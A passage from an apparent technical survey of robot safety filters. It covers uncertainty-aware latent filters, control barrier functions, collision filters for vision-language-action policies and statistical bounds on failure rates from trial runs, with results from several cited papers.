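A world model makes predictions even for situations it has no data on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car and a forbidden region that was missing from the training data. When the car drove into the region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place nearby, so a filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive in.

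To detect such cases, they trained several networks to predict the next latent state from the same data. The networks agree where there is plenty of data and diverge where there is little. Each network also estimates how random the outcome is, so the method can separate ordinary randomness from a lack of knowledge. If the disagreement *u* exceeds a threshold *ε*, the step counts as a failure. The margin becomes

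min{ *ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*) }

where *κ* is a positive constant. Because this margin goes into the recursion, the filter steers away early from states where every available action leads somewhere unfamiliar.

The method has to check the current state together with the action, because the predicted state alone can look ordinary, like the car's safe place. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the method of Seo and colleagues recognised 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for a version that checked only predicted states.

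They set *ε* by conformal prediction on held-out runs, all of them familiar. This limits how often the filter flags familiar steps by mistake, but not how many unfamiliar steps it misses, because there are no unfamiliar examples to calibrate on. The guarantee therefore covers only one component's false alarms and does not bound the robot's failure rate.

The filter still helped in simulation, where an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, across 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a plain latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter's extra caution also raised the share of unfinished runs from 1% to 8% and the share of overridden actions from 7% to 38%. On a real Franka arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 movements that had toppled the tower, and it fell less often with their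 filter than with the plain one. They caution that a prediction can be wrong even when it is familiar.

### Changing the failure set after training

A filter trained to prevent spills won't keep a brush out of one corner of the table. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the filter a picture of the outcome to avoid. A network measures how similar the current latent state is to the picture, and states above a similarity threshold count as failures. Training uses randomly chosen recorded images as the picture, so a single value function covers many possible constraints.

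In the car simulation, the adjustable filter's safety policy avoided the obstacle from 92.4% of the starting states where that was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Making the filter adjustable therefore did not reduce its success rate here, although the picture has to resemble something in the training data.

Agrawal and colleagues also use conformal prediction to set the similarity threshold, so that the failure set includes at least a chosen share of the image pairs that a person would call similar. They apply the same threshold to the value function and assume that its errors are small. The guarantee covers only recognising the failure, because the value function used to avoid it is not calibrated.

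In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) replaced the picture with a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. Their encoder comes from π0.5, a VLA that processes images, text and joint positions together. They used 50 scenes per task to compare a filter given the true object positions from the simulator with one given camera images.

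| Task | Measure | No filter | True positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | Hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Placing a block | Completed the task | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | Hit a forbidden object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | Grasped in the right order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks | Grasped in the right order | 0% | 94% | 64% |

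Camera input explains only part of the problem. Even with the true positions, the robot hit a forbidden object in almost half of the placing and wiping runs, so the learned value function must itself have serious errors. The wiping filter also nearly stopped the work. When Tabbara and colleagues trained a separate filter for each object and used the true positions, collisions in the wiping task fell to 18%. Separate filters were no better than the shared one for the placing task.

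The camera-based filter also performed worse with new objects. In a test where it had to keep the arm away from a named object, the collision rate in the placing task was 26% for objects from the training data and 52% for new ones.

The labels are another weak point, because a filter that accepts any sentence needs a failure label for any sentence, and labelling by hand would take far too long. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could do the labelling. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures, and two models classified every image as safe. Tabbara and colleagues therefore used exact distances from the simulator as labels, even for the camera-based filter, but those distances aren't available in a real kitchen.

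### Testing a learned safe set by sampling

A learned value function can be wrong in any state, but an engineer can measure how often it is wrong. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) does this for systems with known equations but too many dimensions to solve on a grid. A neural reachable tube is a neural network's estimate of the states from which failure within a given time is unavoidable. All other states form the learned safe set.

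They draw *N* random starting states from the learned safe set, simulate each one under the learned safety policy and count the failures, *k*. Then they look for the smallest *ε* that satisfies

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*N*, *i*) *ε*ⁱ (1 − *ε*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ *β*

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *N*. The left side is the probability of seeing at most *k* failures if the true failure rate were *ε*. If that probability is tiny, the true rate is very likely lower. With confidence 1 − *β*, at most a share *ε* of the learned safe set is unsafe.

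One example was a nine-dimensional problem with three cars that must not collide. Lin and Bansal found 731 failures in 3,684,118 simulated runs, or 0.020%, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.021% at 90% confidence. An earlier version of the method allowed no failures in the sample, so a few bad states could force it to discard a large region. Raising the accepted unsafe share from 0.001% to 0.026% made the certified set about 45% larger.

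This bound applies to random starts from the learned safe set with the safety policy in control. It doesn't cover the task policy running alone, and it depends on the simulator being accurate. Real runs would remove that dependence, but few laboratories can do millions of them. If the 15 filtered Skittles runs count as independent, their four spills give an upper bound of about 46% on the spill rate at 90% confidence. That figure covers only runs in which the robot grasped the bag, because Nakamura and colleagues left out missed grasps.

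### When another policy generates the actions

In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute reachable sets from recorded runs, without equations or a simulator. They fit a linear model to some of the runs, then use it to predict the whole course of each remaining run from its starting state and actions. They divide the prediction error at each step by the typical error at that step, and record the largest result for each run. They then use conformal prediction to turn these values into a threshold *q*.

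They then propagate all permitted starting states and actions through the fitted model as zonotopes, adding a box whose size is proportional to *q* at every step. With 95% confidence over the calibration data, a new run has at least a 95% probability of staying inside these sets from beginning to end. This guarantee requires at least 59 calibration runs, however long the runs are.

The guarantee holds only for the policy and the distribution of starting states that produced the recorded runs, as with the gripper's alarm. But engineers often have recordings of random movements or an old policy and want a guarantee for a new policy.

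Huang and colleagues offer a correction for linear systems. They split the prediction error into a part caused by noise and a part caused by small errors in the fitted model. The noise part has the same distribution whatever the policy does. If the model part is at most *ρ* for every permitted starting state and action, replacing *q* with *q* + 2*ρ* makes the guarantee hold for every policy that takes only permitted actions.

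The factor of two is needed because the model error can cancel some of the noise in the calibration runs and then add to the noise under the new policy. Suppose the threshold corresponds to 4 cm and the model error is at most 1 cm. In the calibration runs, the model error may have cancelled 1 cm of noise, so the noise alone could have reached 5 cm. Under the new policy, the model error may add 1 cm in the same direction as the noise, for a total of 6 cm.

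*ρ* is hard to find. Huang and colleagues leave estimating it from data to future work, and their derivation doesn't extend to nonlinear systems such as a gripper touching a mug. Until someone finds that bound, a new policy needs new calibration runs.

In numerical tests of a policy change, they calibrated on a five-dimensional linear system with random actions, then started it at extreme states and applied a constant extreme action. Their sets still contained practically every run, even without the 2*ρ* correction, because the fitted model was accurate. The boxes that a simpler method draws around the recorded states contained 97.7% of runs before the change and 11.3% after it. The more robust sets had about six times the volume. The tests covered only five time steps and involved no robot.

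Allowing every permitted action can also make the sets too large to be useful. For the gripper, the permitted actions include not braking, so the set soon overlaps the obstacle whatever the real policy does. Propagating only the next action chunk, as in the earlier braking check, gives a much smaller set.

### Bounding the action instead of the outcome

The linear model needs measured states, which a camera policy doesn't provide. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds how far the policy's action changes when the camera shifts slightly, which doesn't require a dynamics model. The camera on a working robot rarely stays exactly where it was during training, because mounts loosen and warm up.

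For each calibration rollout, the method draws a random camera shift and compares the action chunks the policy outputs in the same states with and without the shift. It records the largest difference in any component of the motion. Conformal prediction then gives a radius that the difference in a new rollout will exceed with at most a chosen probability. This step only requires running the policy on shifted images, so it also works for a black-box policy.

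To make the radius smaller, Huang and colleagues retrain part of the policy, which does require access to the network. They freeze the large image encoder and add a layer that compresses its output to a few numbers. A zonotope around those numbers represents the effect of camera shifts. They propagate the zonotope through the small network that produces the actions, and penalise a wide result during training. On a simulated manipulation benchmark, this reduced the radius and preserved the policy's ability to do its tasks.

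A small radius doesn't mean that the task will succeed. A gripper policy that never brakes, whatever the camera shows, has a radius of zero and hits the obstacle every time. The radius also excludes the command that opens and closes the gripper, so it doesn't cover a policy that lets go of the mug too early. It measures differences between actions in the same state, so it doesn't show where several altered actions in a row would take the arm. An engineer with a dynamics model could calculate that by treating the radius as a bounded disturbance, as the rover analysis did with position errors. The result would still depend on the chosen range of camera shifts.

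## Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, a running robot checks its next action against an inequality instead of computing reachability over a whole time horizon. The hard part is finding, at the design stage, a function for which satisfying the inequality is enough to keep the robot safe.

### A condition on the next action

The function *h* assigns a number to every state. It is negative in every failure state, and the states where it is zero or positive form the safe set. Each action must satisfy

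d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive constant. *h* may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the inequality therefore never leaves the set. This property is called forward invariance. *h* is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality.

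The rate d*h*/d*t* depends on the action through the dynamics. In most robot models, the state *x* changes at a rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f*(*x*) is the motion without any action and *g*(*x*) is the effect of the action *u*. If ∇*h* lists how fast *h* changes with each state variable, then d*h*/d*t* = ∇*h* · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*), which is linear in *u*. A safety filter can then find the permitted action closest to the policy's by solving

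minimise ‖*u* − *u*_policy‖² subject to ∇*h* · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*γh*(*x*)

A problem with a squared objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and solvers are fast enough to solve it at every control step. If the policy's action already satisfies the inequality, the solver returns that action unchanged.

The policy appears in this problem only as the proposed action *u*_policy, so it can be a black box, and an engineer can replace it without changing the filter. The filter does require known dynamics, because it uses *f* and *g* to compute how an action affects *h*.

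### The filter in the gripper example

For the gripper approaching the obstacle, let *u* be the acceleration toward the obstacle, so braking makes *u* negative. The arm can brake at up to *a* = 2 m/s². A suitable barrier is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the distance that would remain after a full stop, which is also the best controller's value function from the reachability analysis. The distance changes at a rate of −*v* and the speed at a rate of *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − (*v*/*a*)*u*. Putting this into the inequality and solving for *u* gives

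*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

If *γ* is 5 per second and the gripper approaches the obstacle at 1 m/s, then at a distance of 0.30 m, *h* is 0.05 m and the filter requires *u* ≤ −1.5 m/s². The policy brakes at only 1 m/s², so the filter overrides it and brakes at 1.5 m/s². Without the override, the gripper would hit the obstacle.

At 0.60 m, *h* is 0.35 m and the filter blocks any acceleration above 1.5 m/s². Suppose the policy proposes to speed up at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second and then brake fully. After speeding up, the gripper would be 0.49 m away, moving at 1.2 m/s, and could stop within 0.36 m. The filter still blocks the first action because the inequality does not include the policy's later actions.

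The result also depends on *γ*. With *γ* = 1, the limit at 0.60 m becomes −1.3 m/s², so the filter overrides the policy's normal braking even though that braking would stop the gripper 10 cm short.

The filter can also stay inactive while the policy is heading for a collision. Braking at 1 m/s² from 0.40 m away doesn't prevent the collision. With *γ* = 5, the filter still accepts this braking for the first 0.14 seconds, until the gripper is about 0.27 m away. It then brakes harder and prevents the collision.

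An intervention therefore means only that the proposed action would reduce the safety margin faster than *γ* allows, which does not by itself predict failure.

### Input limits, relative degree and time steps

If the barrier *h* is the plain distance *d*, its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't contain the action *u*, so the inequality doesn't constrain the action. The relative degree is the number of times *h* must be differentiated before *u* appears, and for the distance it is two.

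A common fix is to limit the speed to a multiple of the distance, with *h* = *αd* − *v*. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this fails when the arm's braking is limited. With *α* = 2 per second, for example, the gripper could travel at 3 m/s when it is 1.5 m from the obstacle, but it would need 2.25 m to stop. The paper shows that only *α* = 0 gives a valid barrier, and that forbids all motion toward the obstacle.

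The braking-distance formula avoids this problem because it includes the braking limit, so the inequality never requires braking harder than 2 m/s² inside the safe set. If worn brakes could only decelerate the robot at 1.5 m/s², however, the filter would classify a distance of 0.30 m at 1 m/s as safe when a collision was already unavoidable.

The inequality also has to hold at every instant, but a real controller holds each action for a short time, so checking only the start of each action chunk is not enough. At 0.60 m, the filter accepts an acceleration of 1.5 m/s². If the robot holds that acceleration for a 0.2-second chunk, the gripper ends up 0.37 m away, moving at 1.3 m/s, and needs 0.42 m to stop.

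*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a discrete-time version, which requires *h* at the next step to be at least (1 − *γ*ₛ) times its current value, with *γ*ₛ between 0 and 1. To keep the problem a quadratic program, the paper replaces *h* with a linear approximation around the current state, which is accurate only for small steps.

### Barriers built from a policy's value function

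A braking-distance formula works for one gripper and one obstacle, but is much harder to write for a complicated robot. One alternative is to build the barrier from a policy. The value function *V*_π of any policy is a control barrier function, as So and colleagues prove. *V*_π is the smallest margin still to come, and moments drop out of that minimum as they pass, so *V*_π never falls while the policy is in control. Therefore, wherever *V*_π is at least zero, the policy's action satisfies the inequality for any *γ*.

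For the policy that brakes at 1 m/s², the barrier is *h* = *d* − *v*²/2 and the limit becomes *u* ≤ *γh*/*v* − 1. The policy's action of −1 m/s² satisfies this limit if and only if *h* is at least zero. A filter that uses the exact value function of the policy it guards therefore overrides the policy only in states from which the policy will fail, so in this special case an intervention predicts failure.

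The same barrier also works with other policies, but it can be too cautious because it excludes states from which only harder braking would prevent a collision. To enlarge the safe set, So and colleagues treat the filtered policy as a new policy, learn its value function and repeat. For a point moving along a line with limited acceleration, after two rounds the set covered almost every state from which a collision can be avoided.

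The method trains a neural network to approximate *V*_π from recorded runs. For each stretch of a run, the training target is the smallest recorded margin or the network's own value for the state at the end of the stretch, whichever is lower. A network could satisfy this rule by giving the same very low value everywhere, so the method adds a discount and gradually reduces it to zero during training. It only requires running the policy and measuring the states, so it suits a black-box policy. Tests covered simulated systems as large as an F-16 jet with 16 state dimensions, and hardware with two quadcopters.

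Learning the value function removes the need for an engineer to choose examples of states that belong in the safe set. Earlier methods needed these examples because they trained a network directly on the barrier conditions. If the engineer included too many states, no valid barrier existed, and if they included too few, the filter became needlessly strict.

### Verifying a learned barrier

Wan and colleagues list this method among formal proofs, but the proof covers only the exact value function, and the trained network is an approximation of it. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that a network trained on a finite number of states can violate the barrier conditions at other states, even with zero training error. Its method divides the state space into boxes, checks the conditions over each whole box and refines the division as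 needed.

Other methods use the structure of the network. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks to rule out two kinds of counterexample: states at the edge of the safe set where no available action keeps the robot inside, and failure states that the network classifies as safe. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead uses linear bounds, the technique behind CROWN.

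*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proposes two measures for a learned barrier. Validity is the extent to which the barrier conditions hold, averaged over the state space, and coverage is the size of the safe set. Both are needed because a barrier with an empty safe set can be valid everywhere but useless. Neither measure replaces a proof, because even if the conditions hold in 99.9% of states, a robot may spend much of its time in the 0.1% where they fail.

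### Filters around vision-language-action models

A barrier is computed from distances, but a VLA takes images as input. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a filter named AEGIS. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates that object, depth cameras measure points on its surface, and a program fits the smallest ellipsoid around them. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and *h* measures the gap between the two.

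The dynamics model sets the gripper's velocity to 0.2 times the policy's command. It leaves out mass and braking distance, so the guarantee relies on a low-level controller that follows the commanded velocity closely.

AEGIS's developers tested it on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they made by adding obstacles to 16 manipulation tasks. Each task has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. They ran the π0.5 policy for 50 episodes per version, which gives 1,600 episodes. AEGIS reduced the collision rate from 82.9% to 31.1% and raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success rose because, without AEGIS, the policy often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. In the suite of long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

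AEGIS guards only the gripper, but the forearm can also hit obstacles. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) puts five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, each with its own inequality in the same quadratic program. The filter also follows a moving obstacle by tracking points on it from one camera image to the next.

Park and colleagues also track moving objects, but use the policy to decide which ones are obstacles. They found that one attention head in π0.5 reliably focuses on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter treats everything else as an obstacle, and if the head's focus is unclear, it treats the whole scene as an obstacle. They call the policy a black box because they don't modify it, but reading the attention head requires access to the policy's internals.

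Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, compute *h* on a grid instead of using ellipsoids, which fit hollow or curved objects badly. They divide the space around the robot into small cells, mark the occupied ones and solve Poisson's equation in the free space. The solution resembles a membrane held down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else, so it is zero at every obstacle's surface, positive in free space and smooth. They use it as *h* for hundreds of points on the robot's surface and on any object it holds. A uniform grid of 1 cm cells would take 262 ms to process, so they use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task.

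The table shows π0.5 without and with each filter. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four task suites.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collision rate | Task success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Static | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.36 ms, filter only |
| Park and colleagues | Static | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% | 49 ms, including perception |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 49 ms, including perception |
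| Agarwal | Static | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% | 2.2 ms, filter only |
| Agarwal | Moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 2.2 ms, filter only |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Static | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 8.5 ms, Poisson solution and filter |

The times cover different parts of the system, and Agarwal's time is a 99th percentile while the others are typical values. The slowest system still fits within the 50 ms available for each action at 20 actions a second.

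The collision rates aren't fully comparable either. Agarwal counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm in total, even if another object pushed it. Wilkinson and colleagues check all simulated contacts and discard those in which the visible shapes don't touch. When they ran AEGIS under their own rules, its collision rate was 27.0%, so their filter seems to prevent more collisions. But AEGIS completed more tasks, 68.1% compared with 55.5%. The share of runs that completed the task without a collision was nearly the same, at 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for Wilkinson's filter.

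There is less evidence from hardware. Agarwal tested a small SO-101 arm on four placement tasks. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and completed the placement in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues tested their filter on a Franka arm that put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, but they report no collision rate.

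A filter that corrects finished actions can also push the robot off the policy's plan. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the constraint while the policy is still generating the action, which requires access to the generation process. Averaged over the eight scenes in SafeLIBERO's object suite, its collision rate was 16%, compared with 25% for AEGIS, and its success rate was 86%, compared with 80%. The gains varied by scene, and in one the collision rate rose from 6% to 36%. Runs also took about 50% more steps on average. In one scene they averaged 484 steps, above the 300 that Hu and colleagues allowed, so part of the higher success rate may come from extra time.

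### When the perceived geometry is wrong

All these filters build *h* from obstacle positions and shapes supplied by cameras or other sensors. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and both ellipsoids completely enclose what they represent. But to remove noise, their program discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the centre, which could include a mug's handle. The filter would then not account for the handle, and *h* could stay positive while the gripper hits it.

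Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't guard. Agarwal tested how much perception matters by giving the multi-link filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion from the simulator. In runs where the obstacle moved 30 cm, the results were:

| Information about the obstacle | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
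| Position measured once, at the start | 30.3% |
| Position tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% |

Most of the remaining collisions therefore occurred even with perfect information about the obstacle. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, and the filter only approximates how the joints move in response to a command. The filter also lets the policy's original action through if no action satisfies all the inequalities, whereas Park and colleagues use an emergency stop in that case.

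Small position errors did little harm. Moving the ellipsoid 25 mm away from a static obstacle preserved 92% of the reduction in collisions, and moving it 50 mm preserved 73%. The median error in practice was 21 mm. Guarding the wrong object is worse, because the real obstacle gets no protection. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object.

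A filter can lose most of its benefit when its information about moving obstacles is out of date. Park and colleagues tested a filter that received the obstacle's exact starting position but no updates. The robot collided in 70.8% of runs, compared with 76.3% without a filter. They describe their own *h* as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate, because they simplified the condition that proves two ellipsoids are apart.

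The filter also has to account for what the robot is holding. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the calculation, the collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. Even with the object included, the filter can't protect an object that slips far enough in the gripper, or avoid an obstacle that no sensor has detected.

A filter that kept the gripper away from the object it has to grasp would prevent the task, so these filters have to allow contact with that object. They do not limit how hard the gripper squeezes it. A barrier on force would also require a model of the contact.

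### Safe runs that fail the task

Forward invariance does not guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. Suppose the mug is directly behind the obstacle and the policy keeps steering straight toward the mug. The filter removes the forward motion, which is all the policy commands, so the gripper stays in front of the obstacle indefinitely. *h* remains positive throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the failure.

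In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium. A filter can also make the robot circle forever or drift away without limit. Chen and colleagues tune the controller and filter together, which removed undesired equilibria in numerical obstacle-avoidance tests while keeping the robot in the safe set. Their method is for linear systems with linear controllers, so it doesn't apply directly to a VLA.

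With a VLA, the filter can also move the robot into situations that are rare in the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues observed this when AEGIS lifted the arm unusually high to clear an obstacle. The policy then behaved erratically and sometimes failed to return to the task. In Agarwal's static tests, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but didn't complete the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with the five-ellipsoid filter. Many of these runs would probably have ended in a collision without the filter.

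In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests on the object suite, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, but the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. Some runs failed because the policy, once pushed off its path, tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

Policies without a filter can also act safely but fail their task. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and tested them on tasks such as reaching past clutter or around a human hand holding an object. Any safety violation ended the run and counted as a failure. π0.5 succeeded most often overall, with success rates from 35% to 89% depending on task type and difficulty.

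In the hardest tests with a human hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%. The other 38.7% failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues found that policies often stopped too cautiously, moved back and forth until time ran out, or grasped the wrong object. Training on 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500 raised the collision rate only from 10.0% to 12.7%. A conventional planner with exact knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided.

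Counting interventions is a poor way to detect these failures. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps, so an alarm at every correction would sound too often to be useful. The attention head that Park and colleagues use to identify the target seems more informative. In 80 long-task episodes, of which 36 failed, they measured how strongly it focused on the correct object until the robot picked up the first object or a third of the episode had passed, whichever came first. A randomly chosen successful episode had stronger focus than a randomly chosen failed one about 89% of the time. Weak early focus is therefore a warning about the task itself, but the result doesn't provide an alarm threshold or a bound on how many failures an alarm would miss.

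## Bounding a policy's failure rate from trial runs

An engineer can use trial runs to bound a policy's failure rate without a dynamics model, obstacle positions or the policy's weights. The engineer runs the policy *n* times, each time in conditions drawn independently from the same population, and counts the number of failures, *k*.

### From a failure count to a bound

The observed share *k*/*n* is not itself a bound, because a poor policy can be lucky. A policy that fails in 5% of runs still has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. The bound is therefore the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced so few failures. It comes from the sum that Lin and Bansal used to certify a learned safe set, and is the largest *q* that satisfies

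Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ *δ*

where *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is too low, 0.05 for 95% confidence. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, call this the holdout method, because it uses fresh samples that played no part in training.

If no run fails, the sum has only one term, (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the bound is 1 − *δ*^(1/*n*). At 95% confidence, the bound is just under 5% after 59 runs without a failure. The table shows how many runs it takes to reach three bounds at the same confidence.

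| Upper bound on the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 1% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |
| 0.1% | 2,995 runs | 4,742 runs | 6,294 runs |

Small samples give loose bounds. Two failures in 50 runs, an observed rate of 4%, give an upper bound of about 12%.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the bound on the failure rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of runs needed without a failure from 59 to 135, but lowering the bound from 5% to 0.1% at 95% confidence raises it to 2,995. If each run takes two minutes including the reset, 2,995 runs take about 100 hours. A better formula would hardly reduce the number of runs. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, note that the bound used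 here is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which no method can improve on unless it adds randomness of its own.

Vincent and colleagues also use the bound as an acceptance test. An engineer accepts the policy only if the bound is no higher than the allowed failure rate, so a policy that fails too often passes with probability at most *δ*. They tried this on a simulated four-legged robot with 20 random action sequences, ten runs per test, an allowed failure rate of 30% and a *δ* of 0.2. They repeated the test 1,000 times for each sequence, and the sequences with failure rates above 30% passed less than 20% of the time.

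The test offers no such protection against rejecting a good policy. With these settings, a policy passes only if it fails at most once in ten runs. A policy with a true failure rate of 20%, well within the limit, passes only 38% of the time.

The bound also doesn't identify which run will fail, which requires a separate failure predictor. It applies only to the population of conditions that the test runs came from. *Predictive Red Teaming* reports on a policy, trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations, that succeeded in about 65% of runs under ordinary conditions but in only about 10% after the table height changed. A person standing close to the table made almost no difference. A bound calculated only from runs at the original height would be valid for that height but would not apply to the new one.

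### Choosing or retraining a policy on its test runs

The formula assumes that the engineer fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose the plan is 59 runs, one of them fails, and the engineer adds 34 more to reach the 93 in the table. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 5% can now pass with no failures in the first 59 runs, or with one failure in those runs and none in the next 34. Its chance of passing is therefore 7.5% instead of 5%.

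Choosing between policies based on their test results causes a larger error. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 versions of a policy in 59 runs each, and every version has a true failure rate of 5.1%. Each version has a 4.6% chance of completing its runs without a failure, which is within the error the bound allows. But there is a 61% chance that at least one version will do so. The laboratory would naturally pick that version and wrongly report a failure rate below 5%.

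Vincent and colleagues show that if each of *m* bounds, computed from separate runs, holds with probability 1 − *δ*, the lowest of them is only certain to hold with probability (1 − *δ*)ᵐ. For 20 versions at 95% confidence, that is 36%. To restore the intended confidence, each separate bound may have an error probability of only

1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*m*)

In the example this is 0.26%, so each version needs 117 runs without a failure instead of 59. Retesting only the chosen version in 59 fresh runs requires fewer runs in total.

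They demonstrated the problem in a simulation where a robot hand had to turn over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each of 20 action plans 30 times, selected the plan with the lowest bound on its cost, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times. The bound was supposed to hold at least 80% of the time, but it did so only with the correction.

Retraining the policy on its failed runs invalidates both the old count and any alarm calibrated before the retraining. Repeating the same 59 conditions doesn't fix this, because the new policy may have learned to handle those conditions in particular.

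### Bounding the cost of a run

A failure count does not distinguish a 21 N force on the mug from a 200 N force. Vincent and colleagues therefore also bound the cost of a run, a number the engineer defines. For the mug, the cost could be the highest contact force during the run.

Suppose a run has ten equally likely outcomes, with peak forces of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 19 and 35 N. The table shows four ways to summarise them and what changes if the worst outcome is 350 N instead.

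| Quantity | Meaning | Worst outcome 35 N | Worst outcome 350 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average over all runs | 14.7 N | 46.2 N |
| Value at risk, level 0.7 | Lowest force that at least 70% of runs stay at or below | 14 N | 14 N |
| Conditional value at risk, level 0.7 | Average over the worst 30% of runs | 23.3 N | 128.3 N |
| Failure probability | Share of runs at 20 N or more | 10% | 10% |

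Value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the worst runs are, which also makes it the easiest cost measure to bound. The engineer sorts the observed costs and uses the binomial formula to choose which one serves as the bound. With 100 runs, a level of 0.7 and 80% confidence, it is the 75th lowest cost. With 59 runs, a level of 0.95 and 95% confidence, it is the highest. If the peak force never exceeded 14 N in 59 runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will stay at or below 14 N.

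The other two cost measures depend on rare, high-cost runs that may be missing from the sample, so their bounds require a known maximum cost. The method replaces the lowest-cost runs in the average with that maximum. The share it replaces is √(−ln *δ* / 2*n*), or about 9% for 100 runs at 80% confidence.

That can make the bounds very loose. Suppose the gripper can exert at most 100 N and the peak force was 10 N in all 100 runs. The bound on the expected force is 18 N. The bound on the average over the worst 30% of runs is 37 N, far above the mug's limit, because the replaced runs make up almost a third of that 30%. With 10,000 such runs, the two bounds would be 10.8 and 12.7 N.

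Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on three simulated robots, two that walk or run and one that swims. Each robot performed a fixed sequence of 20 actions from a random starting state. The researchers estimated the true values from 10,000 runs, then computed each bound 1,000 times, using 100 fresh runs each time. All four types of bound held at least 80% of the time, as intended. The bounds on value at risk and failure probability were tight, while the other two were somewhat loose. Only the starting state was random, so these tests support the statistics but provide little evidence of how well a simulator represents a real robot.

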